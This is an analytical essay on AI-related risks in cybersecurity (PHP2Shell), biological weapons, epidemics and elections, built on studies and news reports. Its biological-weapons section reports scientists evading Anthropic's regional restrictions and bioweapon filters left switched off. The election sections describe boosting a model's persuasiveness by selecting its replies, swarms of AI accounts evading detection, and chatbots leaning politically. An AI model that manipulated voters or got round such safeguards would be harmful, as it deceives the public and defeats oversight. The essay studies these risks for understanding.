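The flaws stayed secret for about ten weeks while the developers prepared fixes and got them to the largest web hosts. On 17 October, Amazon detected an attempt to exploit the flaws against a decoy server but could not tell how the attacker knew about them. On 20 October, two days before the planned release, the flaws' CVE numbers began circulating online. PHP's developers publicly warned users to prepare and released the fixes a day early. One developer, Daniel Scherzer, published the changes at 6:30 in the morning after four hours' sleep, according to PHP Architect's *The PHP Podcast 2026.10.22* (2026).

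Many organisations shut down their own sites before anyone could attack them. They included Nintendo, the Internet Archive and European government agencies such as the Dutch cybersecurity agency. Wikipedia's operator took some systems offline. *Widespread PHP Flaw May Cause Many Site Outages Today* (Krebs, 2026) reports that Cloudflare, which filters traffic for many websites, had started blocking suspected attacks that morning.

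Attack attempts came quickly, and Cloudflare counted millions of them (The News International, *PHP security vulnerability triggers millions of exploit attempts, Cloudflare warns*, 2026). But an attempt may be a program trying one server after another with an attack that doesn't work. Confirmed successes were much rarer. *5 Latest Updates On PHP2Shell Exploitation* (Alspach, 2026) reports that a researcher recorded attackers getting into decoy servers on the weekend after the release. The US cybersecurity agency confirmed exploitation on 26 October. Another security team withdrew its claim that the flaws had led to a breach at a European government agency, because it couldn't confirm how the attackers had got in.

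On 28 October, the security firm Dream described a breach in which attackers it suspected of links to China took control of 25 servers in four countries, including three in a network affiliated with the US government. Dream found an AI coding tool on the attackers' machines and signs of AI in the style of their scripts, according to The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell Attack Roots 25 Servers, Breaches U.S. Government-Affiliated Network* (2026). This suggests AI helped, though it doesn't show that the attack would have failed without it. The attackers also used a Linux flaw that had been public since May, so slow installation of security fixes probably played a part too.

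The attackers had found about 19,000 possible targets and narrowed them to 240, so the 25 breaches reflect what they were looking for more than how many servers were vulnerable. Still, 25 breaches fell far short of the "mass compromise of every vulnerable web server" that one expert had predicted in AsiaOne's report.

PHP was still making repairs in November, when it fixed seven more critical flaws, one of which came from an incomplete fix for PHP2Shell, according to *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026). *phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell's Attack Path* (Arghire, 2026) reports that another flaw reopened a similar line of attack days later. Shellshock also needed several rounds of fixes, so AI isn't necessarily the reason PHP did.

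### Why there was no wave of break-ins

In December, Irei (2026) asked in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the security industry had overreacted. This can't be judged from the small number of known breaches, because the alarm may have prevented many others. Whittaker, who had expected mass break-ins, gives much of the credit to getting fixes to large hosts early. A few companies run a very large number of websites, so an update by one of them can protect many sites at once.

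Luck also helped, because the flaws were hard to exploit. Greig's article warned on 21 October that AI would let most attackers build a working attack in under an hour. Several days later, the security analyst Adrian Sanabria wrote that, as far as he could tell, none of the publicly available attack programs worked. The forecast was wrong in this case, at least for ordinary attackers. A simpler flaw in equally common software could have done much more harm, even with the same response.

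Whether the AI audits made people safer depends partly on how the attacker behind the 17 October attempt learned of the flaws. If the attacker found them independently, then criminals or spies were going to use them anyway, and the audits gave defenders a chance to catch up. If the attacker stole or overheard the details, the audits provided the information used in the attempt. Nobody outside the attacker's group seems to know which happened.

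I lean towards thinking the audits helped. Calif and OpenAI reported the same flaw on the same day and Wiz followed within two weeks, which suggests that by the summer of 2026 anyone with good AI tools and some expertise could have found it. Calif was working within an OpenAI programme and Wiz had used one of OpenAI's models, which weakens this evidence. But if someone would eventually have found the flaw anyway, leaving it alone would have been more dangerous.

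### Outages without attackers

Between 11 and 17 November 2026, outages hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the US National Security Agency, and a network fault at the Federal Aviation Administration caused the longest nationwide grounding of flights in 25 years. The government and the companies said there was no evidence that the outages were linked or that a cyberattack had caused them, according to the Associated Press's *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (2026). Microsoft said AI did not cause its outage.

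How suspicious five big outages in a week should look depends on how often such outages normally happen. If the average is two a week, chance alone should produce a week with five or more about two or three times a year, compared with about once in five years if the average is one. "Big outage" is also a loose category, and people notice smaller outages once a cluster is in the news.

One indirect connection with AI is that organisations are hurrying to install fixes for flaws it has found, and a hurried update can break things. The US director of national intelligence attributed the National Security Agency's outage to this kind of patching. That is one official's explanation, and it doesn't cover the airports or the banks.

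AI could plausibly make a company's systems less reliable even if no attacker gets in, by making it reasonable to install updates without testing them. Suppose an untested update has a 2% chance of causing an outage, a week of testing removes that risk, and a break-in would do about as much harm as an outage. If an attacker has a 1% chance of getting in during that week, the company should test first. If AI raises that chance to 5%, the company should install the update immediately and accept the 2% risk. After ten such updates, it has about an 18% chance of having caused at least one outage.

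### Does AI favour attack or defence?

Defenders have some advantages. They can search their own code before they release it and ask AI to draft fixes and tests. Some of the strongest tools are open only to approved defenders. A mature program contains a limited number of serious flaws, and each good fix removes one for everybody who installs it. On this view, 2026 is an unpleasant transition in which AI clears out decades of mistakes.

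The view could be wrong for two reasons. Hurried fixes and AI-written code might add new flaws as fast as the audits remove old ones, or the fixes might never reach the neglected servers that pose much of the danger. Justin Timothy of GuidePoint Security told Alspach that large organisations patch immediately, while small and medium-sized businesses without a security budget will suffer most.

It is tempting to think that AI is neutral if it helps both sides equally. A simple model suggests otherwise. Suppose attackers find a particular flaw at a rate of *a* per year, defenders find it at a rate of *d*, and defenders need a time *L* to fix it and get the fix installed. The chance that attackers find it while it is still open is:

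1 − d/(a + d) × e^(−aL)

The fraction is the chance that defenders find the flaw first, and the last term is the chance that attackers then fail to find it before the fix is in place. With invented starting values of a = 0.1, d = 0.3 and L = half a year, the model gives these results:

| Change | Chance that attackers find the flaw in time |
|---|---|
| Starting values | 29% |
| Both sides find flaws ten times faster | 55% |
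| Both sides find flaws ten times faster, and defenders also fix and install ten times faster | 29% |
| Only defenders find flaws ten times faster | 8% |

In the model, helping attackers and defenders equally to find flaws nearly doubles the attackers' chance of success, because the time needed to fix flaws and install the fixes stays the same. The model leaves out leaks and the help that published fixes give attackers, both of which make slow installation more dangerous.

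This is why I think installation deserves more attention than it gets. Giving defenders better tools first is clearly useful, as the last row shows, but the advantage lasts only until attackers have equally good tools. Automatic updates and money for replacing old systems would keep helping after that.

### What a tipped balance would look like

The clearest sign that software maintenance had reached a tipping point would be a backlog of serious flaws that kept growing for several quarters in many important projects, even though they had AI tools and more staff. It would be worse if maintainers were also leaving because of the workload, because their departures could keep the backlog growing even after the number of reports fell. A frightening flaw, or even a very large number of attack attempts, would not be enough to show a tipping point.

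For installation, the figure to watch is the share of serious flaws that attackers use successfully before most systems have the fix. PHP2Shell was a near miss on this measure. Arghire (2026) reported in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* that attackers were trying the flaws four days before the fixes came out and that many servers were running outdated versions, but there were few confirmed break-ins. If the next several emergencies ended in mass break-ins despite a similar effort, they would be hard to dismiss as bad luck.

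If the optimistic view is right and AI is using up a limited stock of old flaws, repeated audits of the same code with equally good or better tools should find fewer serious ones each time. The eight flaws that followed PHP2Shell in November don't show whether this view is right, because a thorough clean-up would also begin with a burst of discoveries. A similar burst a year from now would be evidence against it.

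Some of these figures would be easy to collect. Daubois acknowledges that PHP has a backlog of security reports but doesn't give its size. If large projects published how many reports were waiting and how long the oldest serious one had waited, outsiders could see that a team was approaching saturation months before an emergency made it obvious.

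## Biological weapons and weak pandemic defences

AI could help someone cause an outbreak of disease, but whether the outbreak becomes an epidemic depends on how well society can contain it. Debates about AI and biological weapons often merge these two questions, although the yearly risk of an epidemic is roughly the chance of a release multiplied by the chance that the outbreak escapes control. If someone releases a dangerous disease in 1% of years and a third of those outbreaks escape control, an epidemic starts in about 0.3% of years. That figure would double if releases became twice as common, or if containment weakened until two-thirds of outbreaks escaped. AI companies mainly affect the chance of a release, while containment depends mostly on governments and health services.

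### Several obstacles at once

Uplift is how much AI increases a person's ability to do harm. Its effect depends on how many obstacles the person still faces. Suppose causing an outbreak takes five stages and someone has an even chance of succeeding at each. The chance of succeeding at all five is 0.5⁵, or about 3%.

| Effect of AI | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| No help | 3% |
| One stage rises to 90% | 6% |
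| Two stages rise to 90% | 10% |
| All five stages rise to 70% | 17% |

Raising the chance of success at one stage from 50% to 70% multiplies the overall chance by 1.4, and doing so at all five stages multiplies it by about 5.4. For an expert who has already mastered four of the stages, help with the fifth increases the overall chance only 1.4-fold. Broad help therefore makes the largest proportional difference to people who still face several obstacles, and they far outnumber experts. An expert can still gain as many percentage points. If an expert has a 95% chance at each of four stages and a 50% chance at the last, raising the last to 70% increases their overall chance from 41% to 57%.

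One very hard stage in developing a biological weapon can cancel most of the benefit of AI's help with the other stages. If AI can't raise the chance of success at that stage above 1%, the overall chance of success can't exceed 1% either.

The calculation also assumes, unrealistically, that a group gets only one attempt at each stage and that the stages are independent. With three attempts at each stage, the chance of success would be 51% without AI. The time a group has before the authorities notice it may therefore matter as much as its tools.

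### The laboratory trial

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI helps novices in a real laboratory. They gave 153 people with very little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt five tasks that together resemble the work of producing a virus. They randomly assigned 77 people to have access to both the internet and AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to have the internet alone. The models ran without their usual safety filters.

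Four people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five people without it (6.6%). Chance could easily explain a difference that small.

This null result is weaker evidence than it sounds, because few people succeeded in either group. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rate they saw, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

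Partial progress is more informative. The AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. An unplanned analysis that pooled all the tasks suggested that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a slight hindrance) to 2.6.

A factor of 1.4 raises a stage's chance of success from 50% to 70%, so over five independent stages it would produce the 17% in the table. The trial shows no sign of this compounding. Compounding over the three core tasks would have nearly tripled the completion rate, which is just outside the trial's 95% range. Perhaps the same few capable and patient people succeed at every task, with or without AI. If so, multiplying the stages together exaggerates what AI adds.

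Both groups rated YouTube as their most useful resource, above any single AI model. Watching someone do delicate work may teach it better than reading instructions. Over the eight weeks, the AI group became less convinced that AI was helping, while the group without AI became more convinced that it would have helped.

The trial could overstate or understate the risk. Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory and the materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain, and participants did not have to combine the tasks into one complete project. But the models date from the summer of 2025, and people have since had more than a year of practice with much better ones. Hong and colleagues warn against using the trial to estimate the worst case.

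AI already helps novices much more with biology tasks done on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) compared novices with and without AI on eight sets of tasks that needed no laboratory. Those with AI were about four times as accurate. Experts using only the internet had attempted four of the sets, and the novices with AI beat them on three. The AI models often did better alone than novices did with them, so the novices were not getting all the help the models could give.

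AI therefore seems to help much more with planning than with hands-on work. This is closer to the table row where two stages improve than to the row where all five do. This could change if AI becomes good at coaching people through physical work, or if laboratories automate more of it.

### Anthropic's two thresholds

Anthropic sorts the chemical and biological danger from its Claude models into two levels. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make and use a known weapon. CB-2 concerns new weapons, which take rare expertise to design. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, the safety document released with the model in September, treats the model as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2.

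In November, Anthropic judged that its stronger Claude Mythos 5.2 had not reached CB-2 either. In one exercise, 32 people used the model to write reports on two difficult scientific scenarios, and 27 said they could not have finished within 16 hours without it. Graders estimated that reproducing the reports without the model would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for reports written with Opus 5.5. But no report has yet scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model often misjudged which ideas were new or important.

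The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quotes these results and agrees with the decision (Mowshowitz 2026, *Fable and Mythos 5.2*), but he doubts that this kind of testing would reveal a sudden jump in ability before it happened. He also wants Anthropic to say what score would have counted as crossing the threshold, which seems a reasonable request.

Anthropic has also changed its CB-2 threshold from AI that could "significantly help" the relevant groups to AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). Anthropic says its models may already give such groups significant uplift, so a model below the new threshold might have crossed the old one. The new wording may be clearer, but "below CB-2" is now less reassuring than it was at the start of the year.

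Evidence from actual use is thin and hard to interpret. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes five cases in which working scientists got around Anthropic's regional restrictions and used Claude for research that could serve either medicine or weapons. In one case, safety filters limited a researcher to Anthropic's weakest models, which gave mostly clerical help. Anthropic does not claim that the scientists meant any harm, and it says the cases are not evidence of an imminent threat.

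Andrew Weber of the Council on Strategic Risks, who read Anthropic's findings before publication, called the cases "chilling examples" of state weapons developers using AI, according to The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*. The published details show that trained scientists with laboratories want this help, but don't establish that these people were developing weapons. The trial of novices gives little evidence of how much trained scientists would gain from it.

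### What experts expect

For *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters with good track records about the risk of human-caused epidemics that kill more than 100,000 people. The table gives the median expert's estimates of the yearly risk and the ten-year risk each implies if the yearly risk stays constant.

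| Scenario | Risk per year | Risk over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.3% | 3% |
| AI reaches several specified abilities | 1.5% | 14% |
| AI reaches them, with safeguards on models and on DNA orders | 0.4% | 4% |

One of the specified abilities was matching a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting, which OpenAI's o3 model had already done when the study came out in 2025. But o3 was one of the models that Hong and colleagues gave to their novices, who gained little from it. Either the experts put too much weight on test scores, or most of the extra danger comes from people more skilled than the novices.

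*Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* reaches a similar conclusion about attackers who act alone. It estimates that AI might raise the yearly chance of such an epidemic from 0.15% to 1.0%, adding 12,000 expected deaths a year. Dividing those deaths by the added probability gives about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic, so the expected harm comes from unlikely but very deadly events. Outside reviewers' median estimates were similar, but all of the forecasts were highly uncertain.

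These expert estimates are informed guesses, and too few attacks have occurred to check them against. They also count epidemics, so each includes an assumption about containment. Two experts could agree about AI and still give very different numbers because one trusts public health services more.

The 0.4% figure depends on working safeguards. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's biological weapons filters did not run on the platforms where contractors talked to and rated its models. About 50,000 people had access, according to The Next Web. Anthropic later searched the 133 million exchanges and found no clearly concerning misuse, but said that other similar gaps were more likely than it had thought. Filters on one company's models also don't prevent misuse of models that anyone can download and modify.

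### Screening DNA orders

Laboratories often order synthetic DNA from commercial suppliers. A supplier that screens orders checks whether each one matches a known dangerous sequence and whether the customer has a legitimate use for it. Screening hinders the physical work of making a weapon, where AI has so far helped novices least.

After scientists built poliovirus from chemicals in 2002, private organisations took the first steps to prevent misuse of DNA synthesis. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) describes how US screening then developed through reactive steps by the federal government and private organisations. In May 2025, an executive order left the federal screening framework in doubt. The administration said it would revise or replace the framework within 90 days, according to the Arms Control Association's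 *Regulatory Gaps in Benchtop Nucleic Acid Synthesis Create Biosecurity Vulnerabilities*. The website of ASPR, the US health department's preparedness office, still describes the revised version as forthcoming.

Much of the screening is therefore voluntary, and a customer turned away by one company can try a less careful one. A Senate bill introduced in January would require companies to screen both orders and customers (National Law Review's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (2026)). In June, scientists, security experts and former White House officials called for mandatory screening in an open letter (GEN's *Open Letter* (2026)). The UK government has issued guidance for companies and their customers (*UK screening guidance on synthetic nucleic acids for users and providers*).

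A legal requirement to screen DNA orders would still leave gaps. Most current systems compare orders with databases of known dangers, and an opinion article in The Scientist warns that AI could help people design sequences that these systems don't detect. Laboratories could also bypass the companies by using machines to make their own DNA. The Belfer Center at Harvard proposes federal licences for sensitive equipment and a central screening system that uses AI.

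AI did not cause most of this weakness. The delay to the federal framework is an ordinary failure of government and would matter even if AI stopped improving. But it matters more when AI makes other obstacles easier to overcome.

### When an outbreak becomes an epidemic

Whether an outbreak keeps growing depends on R, the average number of people whom each case infects. R is the loop gain of an outbreak. Below 1, a single case leads to an average of 1/(1 − R) cases in total, including itself. Above 1, the outbreak can keep going until too few people are left to infect. In the simplest model, the share of the population that eventually catches the disease, z, satisfies:

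z = 1 − e^(−Rz)

The solutions change quickly around the threshold.

| New infections per case (R) | Eventual size of the outbreak |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 cases for each original case |
| 0.9 | 10 cases for each original case |
| 1.1 | 18% of the population |
| 1.5 | 58% of the population |
| 3 | 94% of the population |

In a model of a country of 50 million people, raising R, the average number of people each case infects, from 0.9 to 1.1 increases the number of infections from ten to about nine million. The model assumes that people mix at random, that nobody is immune at the start and that nobody changes their behaviour. Real epidemics usually infect fewer people because frightened people stay at home. Even at an R of 1.1, a single case starts a large outbreak only about 18% of the time in this model. Otherwise, the chain of infections dies out by chance.

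R, the average number of people each infected person infects, depends on society's response as well as on the disease. Suppose an attacker releases a disease that would have an R of 1.5 if nobody responded. If testing, isolation and vaccines prevent 40% of infections, R falls to 0.9 and the outbreak dies out. If budget cuts have weakened these defences so that they prevent only 25%, the same attack, with the same AI involvement, has an R of about 1.13, and about a fifth of the population catches the disease.

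An R of 1 is a real threshold, but crossing it is easier to reverse than the change from a clear lake to a murky one. The epidemic shrinks once R is brought back below 1, and R doesn't need to go far lower. The deaths are permanent, though, and a virus that has spread around the world may never disappear, as Covid has shown.

### Surveillance and hospital beds

Surveillance determines how early a response can begin. If cases double every five days, noticing an outbreak 15 days sooner leaves an eighth as many infected people to find. A team that can trace 500 cases a week might contain the smaller outbreak but lose control of the larger one, so late detection can itself push R above 1.

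Governments set up extensive infection monitoring during Covid and have since closed some of it. Britain, for instance, stopped its large household infection survey in March 2023. The Belfer Center's plan to use AI for epidemic intelligence is still a proposal, and such a system would need fresh data from clinics and laboratories.

Hospitals affect how many people a disease kills more than whether it spreads. In recent winters, over 90% of English hospital beds have been full. A hospital with 1,000 beds and 930 patients has 70 free beds, so an outbreak that brings in 100 people forces it to turn patients away or cancel other treatment. At 80% occupancy, it would have 200 free beds. Nurses catch the disease too, so the number of beds a hospital can staff can fall as demand rises.

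None of this measures how close a country is to losing control of an outbreak, because that depends on the disease. But spare beds and routine monitoring help against both natural and deliberate epidemics, so they are easier to justify than a defence that works only against AI-assisted attackers.

### Help with detection and vaccines

AI can already help spot outbreaks. On 31 December 2019, the Canadian company BlueDot, which uses AI to scan news and official notices, alerted its clients to unusual cases of pneumonia in Wuhan. Most governments took many weeks to act, so the earlier warning did little good. Early detection saves lives only if somebody has the authority and staff to respond.

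Faster vaccine design alone would also save little time. Moderna settled on the design of its Covid vaccine within days of scientists publishing the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, but US regulators did not authorise it until December. Even an AI that designed vaccines instantly would have saved less than a week of those eleven months. Most of the time went on trials and manufacturing. To make a large difference, AI would have to speed those up or produce vaccines in advance that protect against whole families of viruses. Vaccine development also depends on funding, and in August 2025 the US government began to wind down 22 projects, worth nearly $500 million, that used the same mRNA technology as Moderna's vaccine.

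Safety filters can hinder this work because the knowledge that helps an attacker often helps a vaccine researcher too. In August 2026, Anthropic changed Claude Fable 5 to block about 85% fewer biology requests, in order to reduce false alarms, but it still barred dual-use work such as virology (Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*). The biosecurity group SecureBio (2026), in *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance*, found that the share of its harmless biology questions that one Anthropic model answered rose from about 37% to 57% in early November.

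Anthropic concludes that filters can't separate good uses from bad ones in highly technical work, and that it should offer its models' strongest biological abilities only to users it has vetted. Vetting would let vaccine researchers work while keeping out most novices, but it would do less to stop a state programme whose scientists have respectable jobs and credible medical reasons for their questions.

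### An old danger or a new one?

So far, AI mostly adds to an old danger. The Soviet biological weapons programme employed thousands of people decades before chatbots existed, and CB-1 covers help with known weapons. By the median expert's figures, AI without new safeguards would add 1.2 percentage points to the yearly risk. This increase is small in absolute terms, but it is four times the original risk, and a single epidemic could kill millions.

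An AI that helped create a disease no human team could make alone would be a new hazard. Anthropic's tests suggest that its models can't yet do this. The models scored low on feasibility and judgement, but better models could overcome these weaknesses fairly quickly.

Weak defences would still matter in that case, but how much would depend on the disease. To stop an outbreak with an uncontrolled R of 1.5, a society has to prevent a third of infections. This rises to two-thirds at an R of 3 and five-sixths at an R of 6. A country that can prevent 60% of infections will stop diseases with an R below 2.5, while one that has let its defences decay to 30% will stop only those below about 1.4. Between those values, whether there is an epidemic depends on the state of the health system. Above 2.5, neither country can stop the spread with its existing defences, but the better-prepared one can slow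 it and keep more patients alive while researchers work on a vaccine.

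## Close elections, mistrust and unrest

The threshold for changing an election's result is the winning margin, which anyone can look up the next day. It is much harder to find the point at which a protest will grow, because that depends on how many people will join once others have. Usually nobody knows this beforehand, including the people in the crowd.

### The arithmetic of a close election

Suppose one candidate beats another by 0.5 points, 50.25% to 49.75%. Each voter who switches takes a vote from the winner and gives it to the loser, so 0.25% of voters can erase the lead. If AI persuades 2 in every 100 people it reaches, a campaign has to reach 12.5% of voters. In general:

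share of voters to reach = margin/(2 × share persuaded)

In a parliamentary seat where 40,000 people vote, that means 5,000 conversations. At nine minutes each, 20 canvassers would need about a working week, while AI could hold all 5,000 conversations in an evening. In a country with 30 million voters, the same margin takes 3.75 million conversations.

These figures are minimums because they assume that the campaign talks only to people who would otherwise vote for its opponent. If it can't tell the two sides apart, half of its conversations are wasted and it has to reach 25% of voters. Persuading an opponent's supporter to stay at home rather than switch sides closes the gap by one vote instead of two, which also doubles the number of voters the campaign has to reach. If the rival campaign uses AI equally well, most of the effect cancels out.

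A close election is fragile because a small disturbance can change the winner, but a change of winner isn't a failure in itself. It also isn't tipping in the strict sense that Abrams and colleagues use, because no feedback sustains a narrow win. The danger is greater if the winner then makes the next election unfair, or if the losers no longer accept the result.

### What the persuasion experiments found

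*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiments so far, in which 76,977 British adults discussed political issues with one of 19 language models. Participants rated their agreement with an opinion before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. Talking with a model changed opinions 41–52% more than reading a 200-word message written by the same model.

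Tailoring the argument to the individual, which many people had feared, added less than half a point. Telling the model to use facts and evidence worked much better. When the researchers had a second program choose the most persuasive replies from a small, freely available model, that model's effect rose from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with a much larger commercial model. Safeguards at the big AI companies therefore can't stop a determined campaign from using persuasive AI.

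In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) tested whether talking with an AI model changed voters' support for candidates. After about six minutes of conversation, a model arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale. The think tank AEI puts this at roughly four times the average effect of political adverts tested in 2016 and 2020. A model arguing for Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters only 1.51 points, but shifts in Canada and Poland reached about 10 points, according to 404 Media.

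In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI with skilled persuaders, including professional canvassers and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win up to £1,000. AI still beat them by 4.6 points. Its advantage seems to come from the number of checkable claims it made, about 37 per conversation. When the researchers limited it to human speed and message length, it made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had trained against it.

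Most of the effect faded in all three studies.

| Experiments | Participants | Immediate shift | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025 | 76,977 in the UK | About 9 points on average | 36–42% after a month, for the model retested |
| Lin and colleagues, 2025 | Over 2,000 in the US, 1,530 in Canada, 2,118 in Poland | 1.5 to 3.9 points in the US, up to about 10 elsewhere | About a third after more than a month |
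| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026 | 6,923 across four experiments | 12.9 points | 1.9 points after 5 to 10 months |

A shift on an opinion scale changes a vote only if it takes the voter past the midpoint. If 0 means certain to vote for Trump and 100 means certain to vote for Harris, someone who moves from 10 to 14 still votes for Trump. But if 5% of Trump's supporters are spread evenly between 40 and 50, a shift of 3.9 points towards Harris takes about 2% of all his supporters past the midpoint. Persuading 2 in 100 is therefore plausible, though the number depends on both how many voters are wavering and how persuasive the AI is.

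### Reaching the voters in time

Persuasion fades, so its timing matters a great deal. In the table, 2 in every 100 people are persuaded at first, and the effect on votes is assumed to fade as quickly as the effect on opinions did.

| When the conversation takes place | Still persuaded on election day | Reach needed for a margin of 0.5 points | Reach needed for a margin of 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|
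| Just before the vote | 2 in 100 | 12.5% | 50% |
| A month or so earlier (a third remains) | 0.67 in 100 | 37.5% | Impossible |
| Five to ten months earlier (a seventh remains) | 0.29 in 100 | 87.5% | Impossible |

A single conversation well before the vote could decide only a very close election. Repeated conversations might maintain the effect, but the experiments didn't test this.

Reach is probably the biggest obstacle. In the 2026 experiments, the researchers paid people to take part, and the median conversation lasted 14 minutes. Few voters would talk to a stranger's chatbot for that long. Participants in the experiments on candidates also knew that the AI would try to persuade them, so it is unclear how well the results carry over to a real campaign (Nature Asia, 2025).

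However, AI companies don't need to persuade people to start a conversation, because hundreds of millions already talk to general-purpose chatbots every week, sometimes about politics. A company whose chatbot leaned towards one candidate, on purpose or by accident, could reach 12.5% of voters. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that developers could gain power by deciding which positions their models will argue for. A slight lean in an ordinary answer could have a much smaller effect than a model told to persuade, but rival campaigns would find it harder to notice and counter.

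### Romania's annulled election

Călin Georgescu, a little-known far-right nationalist, won the first round of Romania's presidential election on 24 November 2024 with 23% of the vote. He had campaigned almost entirely on social media, according to GZERO Media's *In historic first, an EU country annuls an election*. DW's *Romania* (2024) reports that his support had been in single digits before a late surge. The Constitutional Court annulled the result on 6 December, two days before the runoff.

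The crowded field meant that a small shift in votes could change who reached the runoff. The runner-up, Elena Lasconi, finished fewer than 3,000 votes ahead of the prime minister, Marcel Ciolacu, who came third and missed the runoff. If about 1,400 of her voters had switched to him, Georgescu would have faced him instead. Georgescu's place was safer, since he finished almost four percentage points ahead of third place.

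The Polish research centre OSW (2024) describes the intelligence documents behind the annulment. They reported about 25,000 suspicious accounts promoting Georgescu on TikTok, and signs that a state had coordinated the campaign. They didn't name the state but implied it was Russia. An IT company owner had spent around €1 million promoting Georgescu on the platform. The documents also described massive cyberattacks on the institutions that ran the election.

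Running fake accounts and paying influencers doesn't require generative AI. AI's clearest role was in TikTok's recommendation system, which uses machine learning to choose the videos each user sees and can spread a coordinated campaign far beyond the accounts that started it. This kind of AI amplification was common years before ChatGPT. It is unclear how many votes the campaign changed. Many Romanians may have voted for Georgescu because they were angry with the established parties.

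The court's decision was also abrupt. *The Second Round that Wasn't* (2024), a critical analysis on Verfassungsblog, points out that the court had declined to annul the same vote only four days earlier. The court protected the election if the interference decided the result, but otherwise it overrode about two million people who had voted for Georgescu. Either way, his supporters had a new reason to distrust the system.

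Romania held a new election in May 2025. The authorities had barred Georgescu from running, and Nicușor Dan, the centrist mayor of Bucharest, won. The crisis was serious, but the electoral system was working again within six months, so this looks more like a fragile system that recovered than one that tipped.

### The campaigns OpenAI caught

More recent influence campaigns have clearly used generative AI, though often for routine tasks. In October 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* described a Russian and an Iranian campaign whose ChatGPT accounts the company had banned.

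The Russian operators mainly wanted to damage Ukraine's reputation in Latin America. They ran a fake research centre whose local employees wrote much of its material themselves, apparently without knowing whom they were working for. The operators used ChatGPT to create fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings, according to *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026). Some of their false claims spread widely enough to draw official denials.

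OpenAI put the operation in Category 5 of its six-level impact scale, the first it had disrupted at that level. But Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) explains that the operators mostly used ChatGPT to write reports for a superior, and that in most cases OpenAI did not see them creating campaign content with it. The operators had a reason to exaggerate their success in those reports, so the official denials are better evidence of impact than their own claims.

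The Iranian operators invented seven journalists and placed nearly 100 articles in about a dozen outlets, one of which had almost two million Facebook followers. They also generated batches of social media comments, which were the easiest part to automate and seem to have achieved the least, drawing few likes, views or replies. The articles had a better chance of finding readers because real editors had accepted them.

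This fits what Ben Nimmo, an investigator at OpenAI, told Michigan Public (2024). He said AI helped propagandists produce more text and translate it better, but didn't solve their main problem of getting it in front of people in a credible way. Another Russian campaign that OpenAI disrupted in August 2026 also reached relatively small audiences, even though it was elaborately constructed.

OpenAI's reports cover only the accounts it catches on its own service, so they would miss more careful operators and those who run a downloaded model on their own computers. OpenAI says the campaigns it did catch "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age", which suggests that AI has so far done more to save labour than to create a new kind of propaganda.

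### Why sceptics think the fears are overblown

Simon, Altay and Mercier set out the sceptics' case in *Misinformation reloaded?* (2023). They argue that producing more false content changes little, because there is already more of it than people want and most people see very little of it. More realistic fakes also change little, they say, because crude ones already satisfy people who want to believe them. They see the same limits on personalised messages, because campaigns still have to reach their targets and political messages rarely change minds.

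The record mostly supports them. During Russia's 2016 campaign on Twitter, 1% of users saw 70% of the content, and researchers found no effect on opinions or turnout. Narayanan and Kapoor examined 78 election deepfakes from 2024 and found that half weren't meant to deceive anyone, and that people could have made the deceptive ones cheaply without AI. *Production, Persuasion, and Power* (DiResta, 2026) accepts that generative AI can increase the quantity of foreign propaganda and improve its quality, but treats its influence on public opinion as an open question.

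In the persuasion experiments, personalisation added little, as the sceptics expected, but a long conversation with AI could change minds more than they had assumed. Their case now depends mainly on the difficulty of reaching people, and a newer argument about swarms of AI accounts is largely that reaching them will become easier.

### Swarms of AI accounts

*How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) defines a malicious swarm as a group of AI-controlled accounts with lasting identities and memories. The accounts pursue a shared goal across several platforms, adapt to people's responses and need little human supervision. Older bots often posted the same text at the same time, which made them easy to detect. Accounts in a swarm could each write differently and spend months in an online community before mentioning politics.

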